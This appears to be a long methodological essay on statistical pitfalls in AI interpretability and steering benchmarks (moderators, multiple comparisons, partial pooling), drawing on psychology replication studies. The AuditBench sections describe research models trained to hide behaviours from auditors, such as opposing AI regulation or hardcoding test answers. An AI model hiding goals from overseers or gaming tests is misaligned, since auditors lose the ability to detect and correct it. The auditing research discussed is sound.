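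An investigator, GPT-5.1, sees ten inputs with the model's answers and proposes a rule that explains them. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to the other 90 inputs, and the score is the share of the model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. Some investigators also get the output of one tool on the same ten inputs. The sample-only baseline gets nothing extra, while the prefill baseline gets the model's own explanation, produced by making the model continue its answer after the word "because".

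| Extra information | Faithful explanations | No explanations | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sample-only) | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's explanation (prefill) | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

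Gradients measure how strongly a small change to each input word would shift the model's answer, and relevance patching refines them. Both beat the sample-only baseline in all three settings. No other tool in the table beat the baseline by more than half a point in any setting.

Whether explanation quality is a moderator depends on the baseline. Against prefill, the effect of relevance patching is −2.4 points with faithful explanations and +5.6 with unfaithful ones. The difference is 8.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 based on the published confidence intervals, so z is about 3.1. This standard error is probably too large because it ignores that both investigators see the same examples. Against the sample-only baseline, the effects are +6.4 and +3.7, and z for the difference is about 1.0. Explanation quality changes how well the prefill baseline performs, while relevance patching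 is about equally accurate in every setting.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. The gain in the best achievable accuracy from adding W is at most

√( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) ),

where I is the information about Y that W contains beyond what D, V and X already provide. If a faithful explanation gives the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help an ideal investigator. Even when a tool adds information, the limit can be tight. With 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits), the gain is at most 7 points. Real investigators are not ideal, so a tool might still help them by making the same information easier to use.

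The benchmark also sets the number of fields in each rule, which is another possible moderator. In models trained without explanations, relevance patching beats the sample-only baseline in accuracy by 2.2, 6.5, 6.4 and 3.6 points for rules with one to four fields. A straight line fitted to these gains rises by only 0.4 points per field. But the gains in F1 for identifying the fields in the rule are 6.1, 14.7, 23.4 and 22.7 points, and the fitted line rises by 5.9 points per field. The trend is hard to see in accuracy because the baseline already scores 94% on one-field rules, and no investigator gets far above 60% on four-field rules.

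To find out why gradients worked, Zhong and colleagues took the importance scores that each tool gave to the fields in 80 car-buying models and calculated how much of the variation depends on the field's identity, its value and whether the hidden rule uses it. Whether the rule uses the field explained an additional 55.5% of the variation for relevance patching and 19.0% for plain gradients, but at most 2.3% for the other tools tested. For the logit lens, the field's identity alone explained 46.8%. These percentages are shares of the total variation in scores, including noise, not reductions in τ². They conclude that gradients track how the model uses a field when it decides, whereas most other tools mainly reflect how the model represents the task. This does not explain every failure, since the scores from one SAE method that ranked features by their gradients barely depended on any of the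 three properties.

The paper acknowledges most of the experiment's limits. It uses one small model, simple rules, labelled fields and randomly chosen examples. Each field corresponds to particular words in the prompt, which suits tools that score words. The SAEs were trained on the original Gemma model, not the fine-tuned ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure in such a favourable setting is a bad sign for real audits. Their argument is reasonable for these tools as people currently use them, but a benchmark with less explicit cues might rank them differently.

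### Steering and the choice of SAE features

How researchers run a method can also moderate its effect. In Pando, relevance patching's lead over the sample-only baseline grows to about 10 points if the investigator has three examples instead of ten, at least when the model gives no explanation or an unfaithful one. For SAEs, the main dispute is over how to choose the features.

*AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines beat SAEs at steering, and that prompting did best. The task is to make a model include a concept, such as baseball, in its answers to ordinary requests. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

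Steering with an SAE requires a feature that represents the concept and a strength at which to hold it. AxBench took labelled features from a public catalogue and used one strength for all of them. *Steering LLMs?* instead matched features to the tags that users give their posts on the Stack Exchange forums. A feature is a good match for "baseball" if it is active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. The pipeline discards features that seem to have little influence on the model's output and keeps the 50 best matches. It then chooses a strength for each feature by trying 20 values, with 20 answers at each. Cross-validation keeps the answers used to select a strength separate from those used to score it.

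With these changes, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still worse than prompting. The claim in the paper's title, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, therefore depends on which baseline is used.

It is also hard to tell which change mattered. Suppose one feature scores 1.5 at low strength and 0 at high strength, because the text becomes incoherent, while another scores 0 at low strength and 1.5 at high strength. Using the same strength for both gives a mean of 0.75, but choosing the best strength for each gives 1.5 with the same features. The concepts changed too, since the new pipeline keeps only those for which the SAE has a well-matched feature. The study reran AxBench's SAE and prompting baselines on randomly chosen features, which is a useful control if the baselines get the same tuning. A full test would run the old and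 new features on the same concepts, each with both common and separate strengths.

The study guarded against tuning its pipeline to the test by developing the method on one layer of the model and seven of the eleven forums, then applying it to a second layer and the remaining forums. It also tested an earlier suggestion that steering works best with SAEs that have very few active features, and found that denser SAEs could steer as well.

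### Predicting which datasets suit steering vectors

A moderator is most useful in practice if people can measure it before they run the method. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* linked steering success to one such moderator, how closely the activation differences behind a steering vector agree in direction. The usual measure is their average cosine similarity, which is 1 if all the differences point the same way and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. Users can calculate it from the training pairs alone.

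In a meta-regression, each dataset would contribute its steering effect, the standard error of that effect and its average similarity. If the fitted line were 2 + 20x, where x is average similarity, the expected effect would be +4 points at a similarity of 0.1 and +12 points at 0.5. The residual τ would show how far a new dataset's effect might fall from the line.

Estimating such a line requires many datasets. With 36, the number in the original study of steering reliability, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the moderator might account for between 4% and 50% of the observed variation. Splitting the datasets into "high" and "low" similarity would make the estimate less precise. If the moderator is normally distributed, splitting at the median loses about as much information as discarding a third of the datasets.

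The same line of research found that steering also works better when the activations for positive and negative examples are well separated. The two properties are probably correlated, because differences that all point the same way tend to separate the two groups. Either property might be enough to predict success, but a researcher who wants to improve steering would need to know which one matters, and 36 datasets may be too few to tell.

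### A meta-regression with 43 categories

The largest recent meta-regression in this area is *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 64,380 attempts by software agents to fix real bugs. The agents ran in 126 configurations, each combining a language model with a framework that supplies its tools and workflow. The study examined whether signs of success in one configuration, such as few errors or short runs, are also signs of success in others.

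The effect here is a correlation within one configuration rather than a method's gain over a baseline, but the analysis is the same. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a lower value (fewer errors, say) than a randomly chosen failed run, minus the chance that it has a higher one.

For error rate, the average correlation over 119 usable configurations is +0.006, which is a null average. Successful runs had fewer errors in 47 configurations and more errors in 48. Noise around a true effect of zero would also produce an even split, so the split alone is not direct evidence that the signal means opposite things for different agents, although Ma and colleagues treat it that way. The I-squared of 69% is better evidence. With roughly 500 runs per configuration, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.05, so τ, the standard deviation of the true correlations, is about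 0.08. The true correlations seem to vary, but most are probably weak in either direction.

Ma and colleagues then ran separate meta-regressions on the framework and on the family of language models. For the number of turns in a run, the framework explained 64% of the variation between configurations and the model family explained 10%. But there are 43 frameworks and only six model families. When a framework has only one configuration, the regression fits that configuration's effect perfectly, so frameworks would appear to explain much of the variation even if they were irrelevant.

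To measure how much variation the framework would explain by chance, Ma and colleagues shuffled the framework labels 2,000 times. Random labels explained 33% of the variation on average, and more than 45% in 5% of the shuffles. The result for the number of turns is clearly above that range. For error rate, the framework's R² was 35.5%, about what random labels would give, so the variation behind that null average remains unexplained. For the share of actions that run tests, only the model family explained more than chance, even though it explained 32% of the variation and the framework explained 34%.

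### Moderators that stand for something else

Even when a moderator passes these tests, something else that varies with it may explain the result. Frameworks differ in their tools, prompts and settings together, so Ma and colleagues cannot tell which of these matters. They partly separated the effects of frameworks from those of language models by comparing three models across six to eight frameworks each, and 33 models within a single framework.

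A moderator set by design can still be confounded with something else. In AuditBench, the original KTO training data were faulty. Of the 2,240 investigation transcripts in which a scan found invented user turns, 2,235 came from KTO models. Comparing SFT with KTO therefore also meant comparing mostly sound training data with faulty data, and no significance test could have separated the two effects. Reading transcripts for unexpected behaviour revealed the fault. After the data were corrected, the share of responses with invented user turns in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

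Another mistake is to assume that a pattern between tasks also holds within them. Suppose probes gain more over their baselines on datasets with longer texts. It doesn't follow that they gain more on the longer texts within any one dataset. The datasets with longer texts might be about different subjects, and that could explain the pattern.

Among the software agents, for example, weak language models in one framework tend to stop early, while strong ones often run for more than 40 turns. Across models, then, long runs seem to be a good sign. But within 111 of the 119 configurations, successful runs were shorter than failed ones, perhaps because hard bugs take longer and the agent often fails to fix them anyway. Someone deciding when to stop an agent needs the pattern within configurations. To find it, an analyst must estimate the relationship separately within each task and then pool the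 results, as Ma and colleagues did.

### How many tasks a moderator test needs

The statistician Andrew Gelman has pointed out that estimating an interaction can take 16 times as much data as estimating a main effect. Suppose an experiment has N participants, half in each arm, and the outcome has standard deviation σ. The standard error of the overall effect is 2σ/√N. If the participants are split into two equal subgroups, each divided evenly between the arms, the effect in each subgroup has a standard error of 2σ/√(N/2), so the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice that of the overall effect. If the difference is also half the size of the overall effect, its z value is a quarter as large, and raising it to match the overall effect's z value takes 4² = 16 times as many participants.

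The second step assumes a size for the difference, and if the difference is as large as the overall effect, the factor is only 4. When the average is null, this comparison is uninformative because there is hardly any overall effect to compare with. In the split benchmark described at the start, where the method gains 10 points on half the tasks and loses 10 on the other half, the 20-point difference between families is much easier to detect than the mean.

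It is more useful to calculate the number of tasks directly. For two equally large families that differ by D points, an 80% chance of a significant result requires about

k = 4(τ² + SE²)(2.8/D)²

tasks in total, where τ is the residual variation within families. If τ is 5 points and each task has a standard error of 3, the benchmark needs about 11 tasks to detect a difference of 10 points, 43 for 5 points and 171 for 2.5 points. The formula is approximate and slightly too optimistic for small numbers of tasks.

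By the same reasoning, AuditBench's four averages provide little statistical power. Even if the true gap between SFT and KTO is 7.5 points, a repeat with the same standard error would be significant only about 57% of the time. If the true gap is 3.5 points, the chance is about 17%, and any significant estimate in the right direction would be about twice the true gap or more, because an estimate must reach 6.9 points to be significant.

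Testing many moderators on few tasks adds false positives. With ten irrelevant and independent candidates, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 40%. Benchmark tasks have many properties to test, such as length, topic, difficulty, class balance and source, and an analyst who looks at the results first can invent more. Psychologists have long disputed explanations of this kind for failed replications. Deeks and colleagues repeat the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each moderator, and warn that even ten can be too few if the studies are unevenly spread. By that standard, the four AuditBench averages are too few to test even one moderator.

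When an analyst tests several candidate properties, a permutation test can correct for choosing the best of them. The analyst shuffles the effects among the tasks, tests every candidate on the shuffled data and records the largest R². After a few thousand shuffles, they compare the best R² from the real data with the distribution of recorded values. The test corrects only for the candidates in the list, not for properties that the analyst tried informally and then left out.

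### Criteria for a credible moderator

Medical researchers have turned these concerns into checklists. One of the most detailed is ICEMAN, which Stefan Schandelmaier and colleagues published in 2020. For a meta-analysis, it has eight main questions that lead to an overall credibility rating from very low to high. On whether chance could explain an interaction, a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 counts against the claim or at best leaves it unclear, and only a p-value of 0.005 or less gets the best answer.

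ICEMAN's questions need adapting for benchmarks, with tasks or models in place of trials. The table applies seven of them to two claims discussed above. The eighth, on whether the analysts avoided arbitrary cut-off points on a continuous moderator, applies to neither claim.

| Question | AuditBench: white-box tools do better on SFT than on KTO models | Pando: relevance patching does better against prefill when explanations are unfaithful |
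|---|---|---|
| Does the comparison hold other things equal? | Partly: same behaviours, but tools tuned only on SFT models | Mostly: same scenarios and rule sizes, with new random rules |
| Is the pattern consistent? | Yes, for document and transcript models | Broadly, across three scenarios |
| Are there many units? | No, four averages | Yes, 480 models |
| Did the researchers predict the direction? | No prediction reported | Yes, it motivated the design |
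| Is chance an unlikely explanation? | No: p = 0.03, or 0.17 with the small-sample method | Yes: p is about 0.002 |
| Did they test few moderators? | Yes, two training factors | Fairly few: explanations, rule size, number of examples and scenario |
| Does the analysis allow for unexplained variation? | Not reliably with four averages | Yes, the errors reflect variation between models |

The AuditBench claim deserves a low rating for now, although the pattern is plausible and the 56 individual results could strengthen or refute it. The Pando claim deserves a high rating for small models with simple rules.

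## Checking whether success on one task family is real

A method with a null average often still does well on some task family, and papers tend to feature such cases. Some are real exceptions, but the best of many results looks good even when the method does nothing, because the analyst picked it for being the best.

### How good the best result looks by luck

Suppose that a method has a true effect of zero on each of k tasks, and that every measured effect has the same standard error, SE. The largest measured effect will on average be m × SE, where m is the expected largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

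m = ∫ z · k φ(z) Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz ≈ Φ⁻¹((k − 0.375)/(k + 0.25)).

Here φ is the normal density and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. The table gives m and shows what it implies when the standard error is 5 points. A gain is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero.

| Tasks (k) | m | Expected largest effect | Largest effect in the luckiest 5% of benchmarks | Chance of at least one significant gain |
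|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | +7.7 | at least +12.8 | 22% |
| 50 | 2.25 | +11.2 | at least +15.4 | 72% |
| 100 | 2.51 | +12.5 | at least +16.4 | 92% |

A gain of 11 points on the best of 50 such tasks is therefore no evidence that the method works on that task. If the standard errors differ between tasks, the largest effects tend to come from the noisiest ones.

Choosing a family after seeing the results makes the problem worse. With 20 tasks and no true effects, the best five have an expected mean of +6.1 points. The ordinary standard error for a mean of five tasks is 2.2 points, so this group would look significant (z = 2.7). An analyst who looked for a feature shared by the five tasks would probably find one.

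In *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, von Hippel and Schuetze (2025) compare 92 Texas teacher-training programmes using the reading scores of the teachers' pupils. Some programmes seemed to raise or lower scores by nearly 0.2 standard deviations, and seven differed significantly from the average, though chance alone would produce four or five. The Q test suggested some real variation (p = 0.02), but τ was only about 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the largest apparent effects. The data covered more than 200,000 pupils, but half of the programmes had fewer than 30 teachers each.

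### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons, k. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by k, the next by k − 1 and so on. Both limit the chance of making even one false claim, but Holm's method has more power. The Benjamini–Hochberg method multiplies the smallest p-value by k, the next by k/2, the next by k/3 and so on, which limits the expected share of false claims among the significant results. Holm's method is better for claiming success on a particular family, and Benjamini–Hochberg is better for finding families worth testing again. In the Texas data, no programme was significant at the 5% level after any of the three corrections.

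When nobody knows how many comparisons the researchers ran but didn't report, von Hippel and Schuetze suggest a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05, which is equivalent to a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons.

How far to trust a significant result also depends on how many families have real effects. If T families have one and F do not, the share of false claims among the significant results is about

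αF / (αF + power × T),

where α is the significance level. Suppose that one family in ten has a real effect and α is 5%. With 80% power, 36% of the significant results are false. With 18% power, which one study estimated as typical for detecting a fairly large interaction in psychology, 71% are false.

Such claims have a poor record. Von Hippel and Schuetze report that about one in five interactions held up across four large replication efforts, compared with half of main effects. A review of clinical trials found 117 subgroup effects claimed in abstracts. Researchers had tried to replicate only five of them, and none held up.

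Von Hippel and Schuetze are especially wary of searching for a group that benefits when the average effect is near zero. In that case, the group must be small, its benefit must be small, or the treatment must harm others. For instance, if a tenth of the tasks gain 20 points and the mean is zero, the rest must lose 2.2 points on average. Such groups do exist, such as people with bipolar disorder, who make up about 1% of the population. Lithium helps about two thirds of them but does nothing for most people. Avoiding the search altogether seems too strict for benchmarks, because large gains and losses can cancel, as Petri's did on two of the AuditBench behaviours. But a null average is a good reason to demand stronger evidence of a gain on any one family.

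### The SAE and the model opposed to AI regulation

One of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses when users discuss specific legislation. Sheshadri and colleagues present it as a case study of SAEs helping. The model learned the behaviour from documents and was trained with SFT not to confess it, though their March summary describes it as a KTO model. The default agent found the behaviour in none of its 16 runs, while the agent with SAE features found it in three.

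Fisher's exact test suits such small counts. It takes the total number of successes as given and asks how often luck would divide them this unevenly. If the SAE made no difference, all three successes would fall among its 16 runs with probability

C(16,3) / C(32,3) = 560/4960 = 0.113,

where C(n,r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Counting the opposite result as well gives p = 0.23, so the gain is not significant even before any correction. The same test on the other tools gives very different results. The last column multiplies by 672, because the benchmark compares 12 tools with the default agent on 56 models.

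| Tool | Successful runs | p against the default's 0 of 16 | p after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 3 of 16 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Steering towards confessions | 5 of 16 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Activation oracles | 14 of 16 | 0.0000005 | 0.0003 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 16 of 16 | 0.000000003 | 0.000002 |

In scaffolded user sampling, an auxiliary model sets up many conversations and the target model writes the user's next message in each. This tool and the activation oracles clearly help on this model. Even a much better SAE result would not have been enough to show that the SAE helps. If the agent had succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it, p would be 0.016, but correcting only for the 56 models would raise it to 0.87.

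Choosing a model on which the default agent scored zero also favours the tools. An agent with a true success rate of 10% fails in all 16 runs about 19% of the time. If both agents had that rate on a model, there would be about a 4% chance that the SAE agent succeeded at least three times while the default agent never did. With ten such models, the chance of this happening at least once would be about a third.

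The SAE features reported on this model included AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems, and the agent used them to choose its questions. This also makes it more plausible that the SAE caused the three successes. But the features came from prompts designed to investigate an AI model, and such prompts might activate features about AI governance in many models. Comparing these features with those from models with other hidden behaviours would show whether the governance features were specific to this model.

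Relevant features do not guarantee success either. One model cheats at programming problems by hardcoding test answers. For this model, the SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and failed to identify the behaviour.

The regulation model was also one of the 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used to tune their tools, including the SAE's filter for incoherent features. This tuning may have helped the SAE here.

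The case suggests that an SAE can sometimes give an agent a useful lead, but it is weak evidence that SAEs raise the success rate, even on this model. Someone auditing a similar model would have much better reasons to use activation oracles or scaffolded user sampling than SAEs.

### Partial pooling

A corrected p-value does not give a realistic size for the effect. The best raw result is usually too large, even when the effect is real. Partial pooling reduces this exaggeration by moving each result towards the mean:

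pooled estimate = M + B(yᵢ − M), with B = τ² / (τ² + SEᵢ²),

where yᵢ is the measured effect on task i and M is the mean effect. B is the share of the expected variation that is real. If τ is much larger than the standard error, B is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If τ is much smaller, the estimate ends up near the mean. The standard error of the pooled estimate is √B × SEᵢ, treating M and τ as known.

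The table applies the formula, in percentage points, to the actual SAE result and the stronger invented one. It sets the mean to zero because SAEs gave little benefit on average. The first standard error includes the half-success correction because the default agent scored zero.

| Result | Raw gain | Standard error | Pooled, τ = 5 | Pooled, τ = 10 | Pooled, τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 16 against 0 of 16 | +19 | 11 | +3 | +9 | +15 |
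| 8 of 16 against 1 of 16 | +44 | 14 | +5 | +15 | +30 |

Pooling can also change the ranking, because it moves noisy results further toward the average. One Texas programme had an estimated effect of −0.175 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.068, and pooling shrinks it to about −0.01. Another had a raw effect of only 0.06 but a standard error of 0.018, and von Hippel and Schuetze report a pooled effect of about 0.02, which leaves it further from the average than the first.

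### When tau is uncertain or one family is different

The pooled estimate depends heavily on τ, which is often poorly known. Suppose the data make values of 0, 10 and 20 points equally plausible. The pooled estimates for the invented result are then 0, 15 and 30 points. Their average is the same as the estimate for a τ of 10, but the standard deviation is about 14.5 points, compared with 8 if τ were known to be 10. A full Bayesian model does this averaging, weighting each value of τ by how well it fits all the tasks. Software that uses only the best estimate of τ leaves out this uncertainty, and if that estimate is zero, the software gives every task the mean effect.

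Partial pooling can also shrink a real exception too much. The formula assumes that true effects are normally distributed, which makes very large ones almost impossible. Activation oracles raised the agent's success on the regulation model by 87.5 points, with a standard error of about 9.5. If their mean effect is 7 points and τ is 10, the pooled gain is about 49 points. But an agent with a true success rate of 50% would succeed in 14 or more of 16 runs only 0.2% of the time. The assumed distribution is probably wrong here, and the raw result is a better guide.

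One solution is to use a distribution with heavier tails, such as a t distribution with few degrees of freedom. It still shrinks moderate results but leaves extreme, precise ones almost unchanged. Another is to give a task family its own mean and pool its tasks towards that mean. There has to be a reason to group those tasks before seeing the results, however, because giving every surprising group its own mean would bring back the selection problem.

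Statisticians disagree about whether pooled estimates still need correction for multiple comparisons. Some Bayesians argue that pooling makes further correction unnecessary. If the true effects follow the assumed distribution, the 95% interval for the best task contains its true effect 95% of the time, even though the analyst picked that task for its result. Von Hippel and Schuetze object that 5% of the intervals will still miss, so a list of 92 will usually include some false discoveries. They add that the usual priors do not allow for many effects being exactly zero. In the Texas data, two programmes were significant after pooling, but neither remained significant after a further correction. Pooling alone is probably enough for estimating the size of an effect, but a claim that a method works on a particular task family should also be corrected for the number of families searched.

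### A hierarchical model with a strong prior

Hierarchical models apply partial pooling to all tasks at once, usually estimating the mean and spread from the same data. They can support firmer conclusions than analyzing each task separately, but sometimes only because of their assumptions.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compare two invented models on three question-answering tasks. On the first task, which has 200 questions, model A gets 100 right and model B gets 115. On the other two, with 10,000 and 20,000 questions, both get exactly half right. B's true accuracy is 52.5% on the first task, and all the other true accuracies are 50%, so B's true average lead is 0.8 points.

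A bootstrap gives a 95% interval of −1.0 to +5.9 points for B's average lead. This interval includes zero, so it leaves open whether the models differ, although Longjohn and colleagues say it leads to the wrong conclusion that the models do not differ. A hierarchical model gives +0.3 to +2.1, which they present as the correct conclusion.

The hierarchical model's prior strongly favours B. It puts B's accuracy at about 52.5% and A's at 50%, each with the weight of 4,000 answers, which is 20 times the weight of the data on the 200-question task. With an equally strong prior centred on 50% for both models, the interval would run from about −0.8 to +1.0, which includes zero. Most of the difference therefore comes from the prior, and pooling alone would not have produced it.

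A strong prior can be reasonable if it rests on earlier results. But to check one family's success, analysts should normally give the method and the baseline the same prior and estimate the spread from the benchmark. They should also repeat the analysis with a weaker prior. Longjohn and colleagues themselves use much vaguer priors when they analyse a real image benchmark.

### The same sign in every seed

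Another common argument that a family's result is real is that it replicates across seeds. *DOUBTBENCH* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2027) provides a good test of this argument. It examines whether telling a language model that it is unsure of itself helps beyond telling it to check its answer. The effect is accuracy with both instructions minus accuracy with the checking instruction alone.

The benchmark has eight families of puzzles, such as rule switching and planning, and 33 puzzle types. For each of four seeds, a program made 1,600 puzzles by filling the same templates with new values. Six models attempted them all. The mean effect over the six models is +0.4 points, but the 48 effects for single models on single families range from −8.4 points for Llama 3.1 to +8.9 for a Tulu model built on Llama 3.1. Both of these effects are on the same family, learning new rules.

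Luck in generating the puzzles cannot explain this spread. The published intervals imply a standard error of roughly 1 point for each family effect, so if all 48 true effects were zero, the largest estimate would be about +2.2 points on average. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 23 of the 48 effects are still significant. Of the 48, 21 have the same sign in all four seeds. If the true effects were zero, each would have a 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8 chance of this, and we would expect about six.

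But every seed uses the same puzzle types. The rule-learning family has only four, so the Tulu model's gain of 8.9 points could come from a gain of 35.6 points on one type and none on the other three. The family's gain would then be similar in every seed, even though the wording helped with only one type. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other puzzle types.

Extra seeds cannot replace extra puzzle types when the conclusion is about the whole family, just as extra runs could not replace extra tasks in Milletarì and Kundu's simulation. If the true effects vary between types with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average effect over four types has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many seeds are used. A gain of 8.9 points would then be less than two standard errors from zero.

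A flaw in the procedure can also repeat across seeds. Adding the self-doubt wording made Llama's responses more likely to hit the length limit before reaching a final answer. The share that did so rose from 4.8% to 10.1% with a plain request, and from 7.5% to 13.6% when the prompt asked for visible reasoning. The benchmark counts these responses as wrong, which may explain part of Llama's losses. Excluding incomplete responses changed Llama's average effect on the reasoning prompts from −0.3 to +1.2 points.

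The wording of the puzzles also matters. Ahuja and colleagues rewrote 330 puzzles in two other formats without changing the answers. They compared the effect across the three formats for each model, with and without the request for reasoning. The effect had the same sign in all three in only 7 of 12 cases.

### New tasks for the same family

The strongest check is to fix the definition of the family, write new tasks that fit it and run the comparison again. Someone who has not seen the results should be able to tell from the definition whether a task belongs. "Models trained on documents to hold a hidden view on public policy" could work, but "models on which SAEs find useful features" would not, because it depends on the outcome. Researchers would also need to fix the tool's settings, the baseline and the scoring before the new runs, much as psychologists do when they preregister a study.

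For the SAE case, Sheshadri and colleagues have released their training pipeline, so other researchers could build models with new political views. These models should cover different topics and use newly written documents. Running the agent again on the old model would show only whether the 3-of-16 result was luck in those runs. AuditBench has three other models with the same view on regulation, trained in different ways. Testing the agent on them would be an easy first check of whether the gain depends on the training, but it would not show whether the gain extends to other policy views.

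The new test should be sized to detect the pooled effect, because the raw estimate is probably too large. Suppose τ is 10 points within the family and the standard error is 11 per model. An 80% chance of a significant result then takes five new models if the true gain is the raw SAE estimate of 19 points, but about 22 if it is the pooled estimate of 9. With a true gain of 9, a test with five models would have only about a 27% chance of detecting it. For the same 80% chance, testing one family against zero takes a quarter as many tasks as comparing two families that differ by the same amount.

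When new tasks are too expensive, researchers can choose the family using half of the existing tasks and test it on the other half. This prevents a family chosen for its lucky scores from looking like a real success, as long as nobody looks at the second half before choosing. The check is weaker than testing on new tasks because both halves come from the same authors and may share quirks. Neither new tasks nor a split protects against a weak baseline, which would produce the same false gain again.

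Researchers should estimate the effect mainly from the new tasks, because averaging in the original results would bring back some of the luck that made the family stand out. If the gain disappears, they should report that too, with enough detail to show whether the new test was large enough to detect a useful effect.

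## What replication projects teach about effects that fail on average

When a gain disappears on new tasks, its defenders can reply that the new tasks lacked something the old ones had. Psychologists have argued about this kind of reply for a decade. They use the term "hidden moderator" for an unmeasured feature of the setting or participants that determines whether an effect appears. Such moderators may exist, but defenders of any claim can use this reply to dismiss any failed test. It therefore helps to know how often effects that fail on average vary across settings or participants.

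### The argument over context

The dispute grew out of the Reproducibility Project, which repeated 100 studies from leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97 had reported significant results, and only 36% of those replicated (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026, *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*).

In 2016 Jay Van Bavel and three colleagues proposed that context explained part of the failure. They had psychologists rate how much each of the 100 results was likely to depend on its setting. NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can't Prove Anything* quotes Van Bavel's example of a study that would rate highly. It tests whether an advertisement for a "color-blind" workplace reassures African-Americans, and the answer might well differ between Birmingham, Alabama, in the 1960s and Atlanta in the 2000s. A study of how people see abstract shapes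 would rate low. Studies with higher ratings replicated less often (r = −0.23, p = 0.024).

*The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* gives a more general argument for the same position. Physicists can reproduce their findings because the causes they study are often strong and act the same way everywhere. In more complex systems, the connections are weaker, more numerous and more changeable, so results should vary more between studies.

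In *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Inbar replied that the correlation came from mixing two fields. Cognitive psychology studies replicated 53% of the time and social-personality studies 28%, and raters judged the cognitive studies 1.85 standard deviations less dependent on context. Those two differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17. Within each field, the correlation was close to zero (−0.08 for social-personality psychology and −0.04 for cognitive psychology).

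Van Bavel's group had anticipated the problem but ran the wrong check. They tested whether the link between context and replication differed between the fields, and found no difference. Inbar points out that this would also be true if there were no link in either field. For example, beards and height are correlated in the whole population because men are taller and more likely to have beards. There may be no correlation among men alone or among women alone, and a test comparing the sexes would then show no difference.

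Inbar's reply removes the evidence for the context explanation but does not refute the explanation. The two correlations come from only 57 and 43 studies, so their 95% intervals are wide, running from about −0.33 to +0.18 and from −0.34 to +0.26. Inbar accepts that cognitive studies may replicate better because they depend less on context, but notes that the fields differ in other ways, such as how often their studies test the same person under every condition.

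*Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* took another approach to the same 100 studies and found that effects the original paper had shown in several different experiments were no more likely to replicate than effects it had shown only once. If unknown contexts caused the failures, the effects shown several times should have replicated more often. The paper concludes that questionable research practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked, were the main cause of the failures and that context played a relatively minor part.

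### One protocol at many sites

Ratings of context are a poor substitute for running the same study in many places, as Klein and colleagues did in *Many Labs 2* (2018). They chose 28 published findings, had the protocols reviewed in advance, and tested each one in about half of 125 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the findings replicated. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

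Heterogeneity between sites was significant in the Q test for 11 of the 28 effects, mostly the largest ones. Only one effect with an average near zero varied significantly. One effect had a τ above 0.20, and eight others had a τ of about 0.10. Task order and whether participants took part online or in a laboratory made very little difference.

The project's samples averaged about 122 people, so with two equal groups the standard error of the effect at one site is roughly 2/√122 = 0.18. With 62 sites, the Q test would detect a τ of 0.2 more than 99% of the time, but a τ of 0.1 slightly less than half the time. For a reader who starts out undecided about whether an effect varies, a non-significant Q test lowers the probability of a τ of 0.2 to below 1%, but the probability of a τ of 0.1 only to about 36%.

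Small variation of this kind would not explain many original findings whose effects average zero in replications. If an effect averages zero with a τ of 0.1, a laboratory with a true effect of 0.60 would be six standard deviations from the mean, and even with a τ of 0.2 it would be three standard deviations away.

Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, examined heterogeneity in 68 meta-analyses from 13 preregistered multi-laboratory projects. Heterogeneity was not statistically significant in 48 of them (71%), and it tended to be greater when the average effect was larger. They conclude that moderators are unlikely when the true average effect is zero.

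The 71% figure doesn't rule out small variation in those effects. The projects had good power to detect medium or large heterogeneity, but on average only 43% power to detect small heterogeneity, which the study defines as an I-squared of 25%. About three of the 68 heterogeneity tests would be significant by chance if none of the effects varied, and about 29 would be if all of them varied a little. The actual number was 20, so a little variation may be quite common.

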